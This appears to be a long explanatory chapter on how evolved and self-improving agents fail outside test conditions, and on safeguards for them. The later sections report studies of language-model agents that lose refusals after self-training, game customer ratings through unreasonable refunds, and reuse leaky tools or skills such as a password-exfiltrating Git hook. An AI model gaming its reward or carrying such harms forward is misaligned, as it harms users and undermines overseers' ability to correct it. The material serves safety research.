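An agent can score well without exploiting flaws in its fitness function and still fail outside the conditions it evolved in. Held-out tests can miss this if they run on the same robot or in the same simulator, because they share its peculiarities. Agents evolved in simulation can perform worse in the real world, a loss researchers call the reality gap. Agents evolved on real hardware can have a similar problem if they depend on one particular piece of it.

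### A circuit evolved on one chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes using evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's cells, but no clock and no external parts. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than its cells' delays, which many people thought was impossible.

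Every candidate ran on the real chip for five seconds, and its fitness was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. An earlier score that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed. With 50 candidates per generation, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit did worse without them. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis found that they were next to, or part of, the paths of signals whose exact delays were crucial. The analysis did not fully explain how the circuit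 measured time. The circuit was completely inactive while its input was high, but within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, its output depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do this.

The circuit worked throughout the temperature range in which it had evolved, about 26 to 36 °C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone kept jumping to 5 volts.

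Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its fitness by about 7 per cent. But another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked worse on a different chip of the same model.

Other evolved circuits have been even less portable. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator to produce pulses at a set frequency. It produced no output on two other chips of the same model and ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, on a third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The chips themselves were fairly similar, as Whitley and colleagues found that a hand-designed oscillator's frequency varied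 by only about 6 per cent across four of them. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) also found that the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on temperature and on the individual piece of silicon.

### Errors in simulators

Errors in a simulator can be as useful to an evolving agent as stray electromagnetic coupling is in physical hardware. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt evolved software in 1997 to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable wound on two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Evolution quickly produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The evolved controllers applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot, although the real force would have been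 enormous.

Nick Cheney evolved soft robots in a simulator that calculated movement in small time steps. To save computing time, the simulator used longer steps for smaller robots. Some robots evolved to be so small, and their time steps so long, that parts of their bodies sank into the ground between steps. The simulated ground then pushed those parts out, which gave the robots free energy.

Both cases are also examples of gaming, and a designer who noticed them could correct the simulator. But simulators contain many small inaccuracies that don't produce suspicious scores. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, mention analogue circuits that John Koza and colleagues evolved in a standard circuit simulator. Some were impossible to build because they relied on extremely high currents, which the simulator allowed. The simulator also kept the temperature at exactly 27 °C, so selection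 didn't favour circuits that would work at higher temperatures.

### Varying the conditions between trials

The most direct remedy is to test each candidate under several conditions, so that a trick that works in only one of them adds little to the candidate's fitness. Thompson planned to use about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. In the later experiment he used five chips, kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, including temperature, supply voltage, output load and the circuit's position on the chip. He started from the final population of the original run and let it evolve further. According to Gordon and Bentley, robustness evolved in four out of five cases. The chips could test a candidate simultaneously, so the method needed more equipment but not much more time.

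Fitness tests have to keep covering every condition in which an agent needs to work. Adrian Stoica and colleagues took circuits that had failed at extreme temperatures and evolved them further at those temperatures. All of them recovered, but after 200 generations they often worked worse under normal conditions, where they had worked perfectly before. The tests no longer included normal conditions, so selection did not preserve the circuits' performance there.

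Varying the test conditions throughout a run doesn't always produce a general solution. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson evolved circuits to multiply two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible input pairs. Circuits evolved on some of the pairs did not multiply the rest correctly, and drawing a new random set of pairs for each generation didn't help. One explanation is that every pair contains equally important information, so none can stand in for another. Temperature is easier, since a circuit that works at 20 °C and 40 °C will probably work at 30 °C too. The designer can therefore test a few extremes when performance changes smoothly between them, but this gives much less assurance when each case is different.

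Recent work on walking robots uses the same remedy on a much larger scale, with reinforcement learning in place of evolution. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained controllers in thousands of simulated environments at once. They varied the robots' dynamics, made the ground rough, and pushed the robots. The controllers worked on real humanoid robots of two different models, and training took 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Varying the conditions is therefore much easier than it was when Thompson needed a separate chip for each one, provided that a simulator can represent the differences that matter.

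### Adding noise to unreliable details

In *Noise and the Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) built a simulation of a Khepera robot from measurements of its sensors and motors. They evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light with no noise, with about as much noise as they had observed, and with twice as much. When they ran the controllers on the real robot, the behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise had been realistic. Too little noise lets a controller depend on precise readings that a real sensor won't repeat, and too much can favour strategies that depend on the noise itself.

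Nick Jakobi later proposed a way to manage without an accurate simulation of everything. The designer divides the simulation into two parts:

- The features that the behaviour should rely on, such as how a sensor's reading changes as the robot approaches a wall. The simulation models these reasonably well and varies them slightly between trials, so that the controller can tolerate small errors.
- Everything else, including details that exist only because the simulation has to do something. The simulation varies these so much between trials that a controller that relies on them will do badly.

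Suppose a simulator models a robot's movement well in open space but not when it scrapes along a wall. The designer could randomize the effect of touching a wall, so that contact sometimes stops the robot, sometimes turns it and sometimes does nothing. A controller that steers by bouncing off walls would then be unreliable in simulation, while one that avoids them would be unaffected.

Such a simulation can run very fast because most of it is crude. However, each candidate needs several trials, and the designer has to decide in advance which features the solution should use. Bouncing off walls might have been an excellent strategy on the real robot, but evolution in this simulation would select against it. Jakobi's method is therefore less neutral than Thompson's, which tested what circuits did on real chips without assuming how they should do it.

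### Scoring how well a behaviour transfers

A few experiments on the real robot can replace some of those assumptions. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, argue that the controllers that score best in simulation often exploit something the simulator models badly. They therefore made transferability a separate goal alongside fitness and used Pareto selection to find good compromises between the two.

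A controller's transferability depends on how closely its behaviour in simulation matches its behaviour on the real robot. Testing every controller in reality would take far too long, so the algorithm tests a few and estimates the rest:

1. Run a controller on the real robot and measure the difference from its simulated behaviour.
2. Use the differences measured so far to predict the difference for every other controller, on the assumption that similar behaviours transfer similarly well.
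3. Select controllers for high simulated fitness and a small predicted difference.
4. From time to time, test another controller on the robot and update the predictions.

Koos and colleagues tried this on a navigation task with a small wheeled robot and a walking task with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints. In both tasks, about ten experiments on the real robot were enough to find efficient controllers that transferred well. The six-legged robot that recovered from damage also needed few real trials, since each one changed its predictions for gaits it had not tried.

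This approach favours behaviours that the simulator predicts correctly, which are not always the best ones. A gait that is mediocre in simulation and excellent in reality counts as a poor match, just like one that works in simulation and falls over in reality. Stoica and colleagues tested some of each generation's circuits in simulation and others on hardware, which selects for circuits that work in both. Gordon and Bentley report that Stoica's group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in simulation and on the chip, to find inventions the simulator can't represent. The same measurement could therefore make a search safer or more adventurous, depending on whether the fitness function penalises or rewards the mismatch.

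Another option is to use the mismatch to correct the simulator. In *ASAP*, Tairan He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to copy agile human movements, then recorded what the real robot did. They used the recordings to train a second model, which adjusted the simulated robot's actions until its movements matched the real ones, and then trained the controller further in the corrected simulation. On the real robot, it followed the intended movements more accurately than controllers trained with randomised conditions alone. This also used reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary search could use a corrected simulator in the same way. The correction is most trustworthy for movements like the recorded ones, so it may not hold for a very different movement found by the search.

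### Selecting on the worst result

When a candidate has several scores from different conditions, the designer still has to combine them. An average can hide a serious failure, as with these two imaginary delivery robots:

| Robot | Success on dry floors | On wet floors | On carpet | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 25% | **70%** | 25% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 60% | 65% | **60%** |

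Robot A is better if the designer can keep it off carpets. If not, its average is a poor guide to its reliability, and selecting by each robot's worst result would favor B.

In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson suggests making fault tolerance part of the task instead of adding spare components. Thompson used worst-case selection to make a robot's controller resistant to faults. The controller used a table stored in memory, and a fault meant that one bit of the table was stuck at 0 or 1. Testing every controller with every possible fault would have taken too long, so Thompson averaged the whole population's tables into one representative controller and used it to identify the most damaging fault in each generation.

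The population he started with already tolerated most faults. As selection concentrated on the worst fault, the controllers became less tolerant of others, but the search eventually found controllers that could tolerate any single fault. A designer who had stopped the experiment halfway might have concluded that worst-case selection made the controllers less reliable.

Worst-case scores can also bring back the bootstrap problem, because every candidate scores zero if one condition is impossible for the whole early population. They are more vulnerable to bad luck than average scores, too. Suppose a robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time in each of five conditions, and the designer gives it 12 trials in each. Its worst result will typically be success in only about two thirds of trials, although all the conditions are equally hard for it. Without more trials per condition, the designer may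 select robots that happened to avoid an unlucky batch of trials.

### When the best agent was lucky

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. In Thompson's first generation, the highest-scoring circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. It could not do the task at all, and it scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise.

Suppose 100 agents each truly solve 50 per cent of tasks, and the designer tries each one on 60 tasks. If *p* is the true success rate and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error of an agent's score is

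√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 100 such scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The winner will therefore appear to solve about 66 per cent of tasks, although it is no better than the others. The inflation grows with the number of agents and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Equal agents compared | Best score with 60 tasks each | With 240 tasks | With 960 tasks |
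|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 100 | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 60% | 55% |

Halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks. (These figures assume that luck affects each agent separately. If all the agents attempt the same 60 tasks, an easy set raises everyone's score and doesn't affect the ranking.)

Retesting the leader on fresh tasks removes the effect of its earlier luck, so in this example its expected score falls back to 50 per cent. An algorithm that copies its best candidate into the next generation can routinely retest the copy, which takes one more evaluation. If it keeps the old score instead, a lucky candidate can stay ranked above better ones for many generations.

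In practice, some agents are better than others. If the true success rates average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points, the first-round winner scores about 69 per cent, but its true rate is only about 55 per cent. The best of the 100 agents has a true rate of about 60 per cent.

Suppose the designer gives the ten highest scorers another 240 tasks each and picks the best on the new tasks alone. The true rate of the chosen agent rises to about 58 per cent. The two rounds use 8,400 trials, whereas giving all 100 agents 300 tasks each would use 30,000. Retesting improves the choice as well as the estimate, because most of the extra trials go to agents that might be the best.

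The chosen agent's score in the second round will still be too high, at about 61 per cent, so an unbiased estimate needs a third, held-out set of tasks.

Running more trials per candidate also leaves time to test fewer candidates. Thompson thought an evaluation should be just accurate enough to stop noise from hiding the small improvements that evolution builds on. But short tests can let faults persist. The oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved drifted by as much as 100 Hz from its target even on its original chip, and they suspected its one-second test might have been too short to select for a steady frequency.

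### Whether robustness costs creativity

Thompson's circuit was small because evolution could use physical effects that engineers deliberately avoid. He thought it reasonable to say that it used much less silicon than a human design for the same task would, though he admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. Nobody knew how to get this behavior from 32 cells by ordinary methods, but the circuit's dependence on the chip's physics made it unreliable elsewhere.

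Engineers usually make digital circuits portable by following strict design rules. For example, they let signals settle before using them, typically by waiting for the next clock tick, so that small differences between chips don't matter. Imposing those rules on evolution would have made the circuits more portable but ruled out Thompson's circuit. Testing under varied conditions excludes only circuits that fail, so the search can still find other unconventional ones.

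In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) again tested circuits across a range of conditions, but this time they supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that evolution could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly. This had been impossible with the original circuit, so the new one no longer depended on unexplained properties of one chip. It was still unconventional, with many brief transient signals in the simulation, and standard design methods would have been unlikely to lead to it.

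This suggests that selecting for robustness removed the most fragile tricks and left other kinds of originality. However, the evidence comes from one circuit, and the clock may have mattered as much as the varied conditions. A clock gives every chip the same stable measure of time. The first circuit had to get its timing from its own components.

Sometimes a designer can keep the specialised solution and adapt it to each device. Thompson's tests took five seconds each, and at that rate the 100 generations that restored his circuit in its new position would take about seven hours. That is too long for a cheap chip, but faster adjustments can be practical. Gordon and Bentley describe engineers using evolution to tune mobile telephone filters after manufacture. This compensated for small differences between components, so manufacturers could use cheaper components and discard fewer filters.

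Unconventional solutions are also harder to trust over long periods, because a circuit can work for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour. A five-second test won't reveal this, and even the longest practical fitness test may be too short. Analysis of Thompson's original circuit provided some reassurance that testing could not. The whole circuit returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so a fault is very unlikely to build up from one cycle to the next. The researchers could establish this without knowing how the circuit told the two tones apart.

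## Keeping agents acceptable when they go on evolving in use

When agents keep evolving after release, tests of the released version become less and less reliable as a guide to the version people are using. Thompson's circuit avoided this problem because it stopped changing when the experiment ended, so an analysis of it remained true. Selection also changes after release, because anything that helps a behaviour get copied then acts as fitness, whether or not anyone has specified it.

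### Robots that evolve without a central score

Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, define embodied evolution in a group of robots by three features: no central authority selects parents, controllers change while the robots work, and all the robots evolve at the same time, exchanging "genomes" that encode their controllers. Such robots could adapt to places that nobody can model in advance. They also avoid the reality gap, because their controllers keep evolving in the environment where the robots work.

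The mEDEA algorithm evolves robots while they operate, without a fitness function. In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, 2012), each robot broadcasts its genome over a short distance and stores any genomes it receives. At the end of a fixed lifetime, the robot deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored ones at random, mutates it and starts again. A robot that has received no genomes stops and waits for another robot to pass.

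Although each robot chooses at random, some genomes spread faster than others. If every robot ends up with four genomes to choose from, a genome whose robot meets eight others in its lifetime can expect two copies in the next generation, while one whose robot meets only two can expect half a copy. Selection disappears if every robot meets every other, because all genomes then have the same chance.

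In one experiment, simulated robots could sense the direction and distance of a "sun" that gave them no energy or other direct benefit. In 59 per cent of the runs examined, the robots evolved to gather at the sun. In another 8 per cent they gathered at the opposite end of the arena, and in 20 per cent they died out. Among runs with at least 50 robots, they gathered at the sun in 85 per cent. Nobody had set gathering as a goal, but the sun was a good place to meet other robots and pass on a genome. If the designer had wanted the robots to spread out and survey the area, the rule for exchanging genomes would have worked against that goal.

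The same rule also helped robots cope with change. Bredeche and colleagues let 100 simulated robots evolve for 75 generations without needing food, then suddenly made them collect it. The number of active robots fell and then recovered, and the population died out in only three of 100 runs. The robots came to travel further and, in some conditions, to steer towards food. However, the simulation refuelled robots that had run out of energy, which made recovery easier.

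The researchers also ran mEDEA on up to 20 real robots. In one run with 19 robots, most gathered near the sun. When somebody moved the sun, the number of active robots dropped to 14, then rose to 18 as the group moved to the new location. These robots had an additional safeguard against extinction, because any robot inactive for five generations got a new random genome.

### Adding a task to survival

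A designer usually wants robots to do more than survive and meet one another. The MONEE system, described in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014), adds a task to mEDEA. Each robot is active for about 2,000 time steps and earns a credit for each puck it drives over. It then stands still for 200 steps as an "egg" and receives genomes from passing robots. Each genome arrives with its robot's credits, and the egg favours the genomes with the most. To reproduce, a controller must therefore reach eggs and be selected over the other genomes there.

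In simulations with 100 robots, those running MONEE collected far more pucks than those running mEDEA, which collected them only by accident. In both systems, the number of genomes reaching eggs levelled off at about 40 per 1,000 steps, so the task did not make the robots worse at spreading their genomes. But collecting pucks and spreading genomes hardly conflicted, as Haasdijk and colleagues acknowledge, because moving around helped with both.

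They also gave the robots two tasks, collecting green pucks and collecting red ones. Each egg set an exchange rate that made credits for the scarcer colour worth more. For example, if the genomes in an egg had earned 30 green credits and 10 red ones, a red credit would count three times as much as a green one. When robots that collected both colours moved more slowly, most populations without the exchange rate ended up collecting almost entirely one colour, but with it they collected both in roughly equal amounts. The exchange rate stopped working when the pressure to specialise was so strong that each robot had to choose one colour.

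Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, then made the task dangerous by having each puck remove a fixed percentage of a robot's remaining life. A robot with 1,000 steps left would have 512 after three pucks with a 20 per cent penalty, and 125 with a 50 per cent penalty.

When eggs did not use credits, the robots evolved to avoid harmful pucks. With credits in use, they collected pucks at almost the same rate while active at a 20 per cent penalty as at zero. The rate dropped noticeably at 50 per cent, but they still collected many more pucks than robots that had no task and faced harmless pucks. Haasdijk found this surprising, since a robot that dies early reaches fewer eggs.

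To explain this, Haasdijk measured how strongly robots' behaviour correlated with their number of offspring. Without a task, the correlation for distance travelled was about 0.1. With the task, the correlation for pucks collected was clearly higher at penalties up to 20 per cent and slightly higher at 50 per cent. The comparison is rough because it uses different behaviours from different runs, but it suggests that the written reward was the stronger of the two pressures.

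Death also had few consequences in this experiment. A robot that used up its life became an egg and then restarted with a new controller, whereas a real robot that ran down its battery in a mine might be lost. A designer who adds a task reward to evolving robots should therefore expect it to override unwritten demands, such as looking after the hardware, and should write those demands down too.

Scoring is harder in the field than in a simulator. Bredeche and colleagues point out in their review that each new controller starts wherever the last one left the robot, so a good controller may score badly because it started in a corner. The robots also score themselves individually. Nobody has found a general way for them to estimate their contribution to the group while they work, which limits the use of difference evaluations or selection of whole groups. The tasks in this research have been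 simple, such as navigation and foraging.

### Four ways a language-model agent can change

A self-evolving language-model agent is often a single agent that edits itself and tends to keep whatever seems to have worked. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when this leads to unintended harm. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

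Some systems retrain their own language model on tasks they have invented. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested gave fewer safe responses after such training, even though the training data could be free of explicitly harmful content. One computer-using agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it retrained itself, but did neither afterwards.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent attempted a set of real programming problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put these strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code. In the workflow experiment, an algorithm spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent solved ordinary coding problems. The next table shows how each agent responded to harmful requests and what happened when the researchers added a safety instruction.

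| Part that evolved | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers, then combined them or chose one. That second step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

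Memory can also lead an agent to game a score that nobody gave it as a goal. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

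The researchers also wrote 40 short histories of this kind and showed them to seven leading models. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 per cent of cases, and never did so without the histories. Telling them to treat memories as references instead of rules reduced the figure to 51.4 per cent. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these figures show how easily memory can mislead an agent, but not how often it will in ordinary use.

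Shao and colleagues tested agents' use of tools with 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to create a tool, and in the second, using that tool carelessly would be a security risk. Averaged over eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious of six models rejected only 7.3 per cent of them. Explicitly telling that model to check for danger raised its rejection rate to 69.0 per cent.

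None of these instructions solved the problem. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) still found reward hacking and unsafe reuse of tools in newer models, and concluded that safety reminders gave "only superficial protection". But agents that interacted on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, may not have become less safe, so an agent can sometimes keep learning from its surroundings without such a decline in safety.

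### Unsafe skills that outlast the task

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to write a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when programmers use the version-control system Git. The hook sends local configuration files, which may contain passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure as a skill that it can reuse. Much later, someone innocently asks for the project's standard hooks, and the agent installs one that leaks the new user's files.

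To measure how often this happens, Mao and colleagues ran agents through sequences of 21 tasks. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three related but harmless ones, and the agent could update its skills after each block. The last three tasks were harmless and took place in a new session. The researchers erased everything except the skills between tasks, so any lasting change had to come from the skills. They tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills, each on 25 such sequences:

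| Result | Combinations, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Completed more harmless tasks during learning than without skill learning | 15 |
| Did more harm on malicious tasks than without skill learning | 17 |
| Wrote at least one unsafe skill | 21 |
| Retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 |
| Caused harm in the new session | 15 |

A designer who chose among the methods by usefulness alone would miss most of this harm. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the new session, the agent also completed more harmless tasks in that session than an agent without learned skills did.

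The drop from 21 to 15 shows that writing an unsafe skill does not always lead to harm, because the agent also has to find the skill and follow it. One method wrote very general unsafe skills for the OpenClaw agent, which never retrieved them in the new session. But those skills remained in the library, and the agent might have retrieved them for a different request.

The malicious tasks were clearly the main cause. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent, while usefulness hardly changed. In two combinations they studied more closely, three malicious tasks raised harm from 16.0 to 35.3 per cent, and six more raised it only to 41.3 per cent. But half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, and the researchers had built those around weaknesses they already knew about. Most users' agents probably see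 a much smaller share of malicious requests, though the sharp rise after three tasks suggests that even a few can make an agent more harmful.

### Repairing skills as the agent writes and reuses them

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeEvolve, which works with any method for learning skills:

1. When the method proposes a skill, a critic gives it a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. The critic also sees the skill's lineage, a record of where it came from, how it has changed and what happened when the agent used it.
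2. A second component deletes those passages or narrows rules that are too general. It can never add text. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score.
3. When the agent looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk.
4. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent retrieved for it gets a mark against it. SafeEvolve retires a skill with too many marks.

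Deleting a step can also break the useful part of a skill. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, therefore first tests each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks. If the repaired skill is too much less useful, SafeEvolve-UP quarantines the original, which it can restore later.

The researchers tested both versions on OpenClaw with two learning methods. They compared them with SecureClaw, which checks the agent's set-up against fixed rules, and ClawKeeper, which includes a separate program that watches the agent. They also tried a version of SafeEvolve that considered only usefulness. These are the results in the new session:

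| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm by more than 80%. Usefulness stayed within 0.4 percentage points while the agent was learning but fell by 12.7 points in the new session. SafeEvolve-UP reduced that loss to 1.3 points but was slightly less safe.

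SecureClaw, however, did better than SafeEvolve-UP on both harm and usefulness. Each row covers only 150 tasks, of which SafeEvolve caused harm in six, SecureClaw in seven and SafeEvolve-UP in eight. Such small differences could easily be due to chance. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills. Each retrieval is another opportunity for harm, so this could matter over a longer period, but the experiment was too short to show it.

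Much of the lost usefulness seems to come from retiring skills. Without retirement, the agent completed 60.7 per cent of its harmless tasks and caused harm in 5.3 per cent, but it retrieved unsafe skills twice as often. None of the safeguards did much to stop agents from carrying out malicious requests. During learning, the agents still carried out at least 66 per cent of these requests, compared with 70 per cent without a safeguard.

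### Testing changes and undoing them

The simplest safeguard is to test a change before accepting it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it checks that a new agent can still edit code. But testing only the changed part can miss failures that depend on how the agent uses that part. In Shao and colleagues' tool experiment, the tool was unsafe in 34.5 per cent of cases. In another 31.0 per cent, the agent made a safe tool but used it unsafely, so even a perfect check of each new tool would have missed nearly half of the failures.

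One of their agents, for example, wrote a tool that removed names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues therefore suggest scanning each tool before adding it and having a language model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new context. They did not test this procedure, but SafeEvolve's results give some support to checking at both stages.

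Small errors in testing also add up when an agent never stops changing. Suppose one change in 100 is harmful and the tests catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones. One change in 1,000 is then both harmful and missed, so after 1,000 changes there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one harmful change has got through. Occasional tests of the whole agent can catch what the tests of single changes missed, but the customer-service agent shows that an agent's behaviour can collapse between tests.

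When a test finds a problem, the designer needs to be able to reverse the change that caused it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to an agent's prompts, memory, tools and control code are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to its language model. A designer who keeps each version and its lineage can restore an earlier one and remove the skills that descend from a bad one. This doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as leaking passwords through a Git hook.

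The system must also have a rule for when to roll back changes. Ren and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm from the 1990s, which undid a program's changes to itself unless they led to lasting increases in reward. That algorithm would not have helped the customer-service agent, because the harmful change raised its ratings. The rollback rule has to include a measure of harm separate from the score the agent is improving.

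That measure is of little use if the agent can alter it. MONEE's genomes contained only the connection strengths of a robot's neural network, while the code that counted credits was the same in every robot. The robots could therefore evolve to collect more pucks, but not to misreport how many. Language-model agents often have access to much more of their own machinery, including their configuration, tools and logs. A designer can keep the safety tests, version history and rollback controls on a separate system that the agent cannot write to. Evolution then cannot improve those parts, so people have to update them as the agent changes.

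### Proving that a change is safe

Tests cover only some situations, but a proof can cover every situation in a model. The most ambitious version of this idea is the Gödel machine, which requires a proof that each change will help. Diana Gordon took a narrower approach in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). The agents follow plans written as finite-state machines, which list the situations an agent can be in and the moves between them. These plans evolve while the agents are in use. A verifier checks each plan against required properties before use and after every change, and the agent repairs any plan that fails.

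Rechecking a whole plan can take too long for an agent that has to respond quickly. Gordon proved that some kinds of change always preserve some kinds of property, so the agent can skip the check in those cases. For other changes, Gordon developed faster algorithms that build on the earlier verification.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital robot's plan lists the moves it can make between rooms, and that it must never enter the operating theatre. If evolution deletes a move, the robot has fewer routes, so a safe plan remains safe. If evolution adds a move from the corridor to the laundry, the verifier only has to check whether that move opens a route to the theatre. Whether a change is safe also depends on the property being verified. Deleting a move might remove the only route to the charger, which would break a rule that the robot must always be able to recharge.

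This approach still leaves evolution free to find any plan that satisfies the properties, but it relies on three things that language-model agents usually lack. The first is a manageable list of situations, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and on whatever text it reads. Gordon's faster checks also rely on knowing which behaviour a change can affect, but one new sentence in an agent's memory could influence any later decision. Finally, somebody has to state the property precisely, and "remove identifying details" is hard to define when an age is harmless in one set of records and identifies a patient in another.

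Proofs can still cover ordinary software around the agent. For example, a designer could prove that a small program blocks every message to an unapproved address. The proof would hold however the agent evolved, as long as all the agent's messages went through that program, but it would not show that messages to approved addresses were acceptable.

### Whether safety has to come before deployment

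Given these gaps, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-ended AI needs its own safety research. A 2026 version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, goes further and calls for work on the risks before large-scale deployment.

Their argument starts from a definition. Let *A*ₜ be what a system produces at time *t*, and let *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*) be the expected error when an observer who has watched until time *t* tries to predict a product *A*. An open-ended system has two properties:

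- It is novel. For any times *t* < *t*′, there is a later time *t*\* with *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ\*) > *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ′).
- It is learnable. For any times *t* < *t*′ < *t*\*, *L*(*M*ₜ′, *A*ₜ\*) < *L*(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ\*).

The first property means that an observer who stops learning will always face some later product that is harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues infer that a risk assessment done only at release will not remain sound. The agent's goals may also change as it evolves, and components that are safe separately may interact badly. Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment is a small example of the last problem.

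The definition doesn't determine how dangerous the products will be. Nobody could predict which cap sets FunSearch would find, but every one was valid because fixed code built it. Novelty makes the details unpredictable but may leave a particular constraint intact. Under the second property, an observer who keeps watching also gets better at predicting what comes next, which supports continued monitoring as much as delay.

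Sheth and colleagues also argue that a designer can't have speed, novelty and safety all at once, though they don't measure this trade-off. A search for new drugs might have to go slowly so that people can check the results, while more risk could be acceptable in a game. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, two of the existing safeguards reduced harm and slightly increased usefulness, so safety need not always reduce performance. However, the experiment measured success on routine tasks, not originality.

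The best argument for letting agents continue to evolve is that freezing them is risky too. The mEDEA robots were under no pressure to evolve a way of finding food until they suddenly needed it, and a population frozen just before that point would probably have run out of energy. Sheth and colleagues themselves accept that some problems need a search without a fixed objective. They also mention researchers who use this kind of open-ended search to make language models safer, using MAP-Elites to find many different prompts that make a model misbehave and then training the model to resist them.

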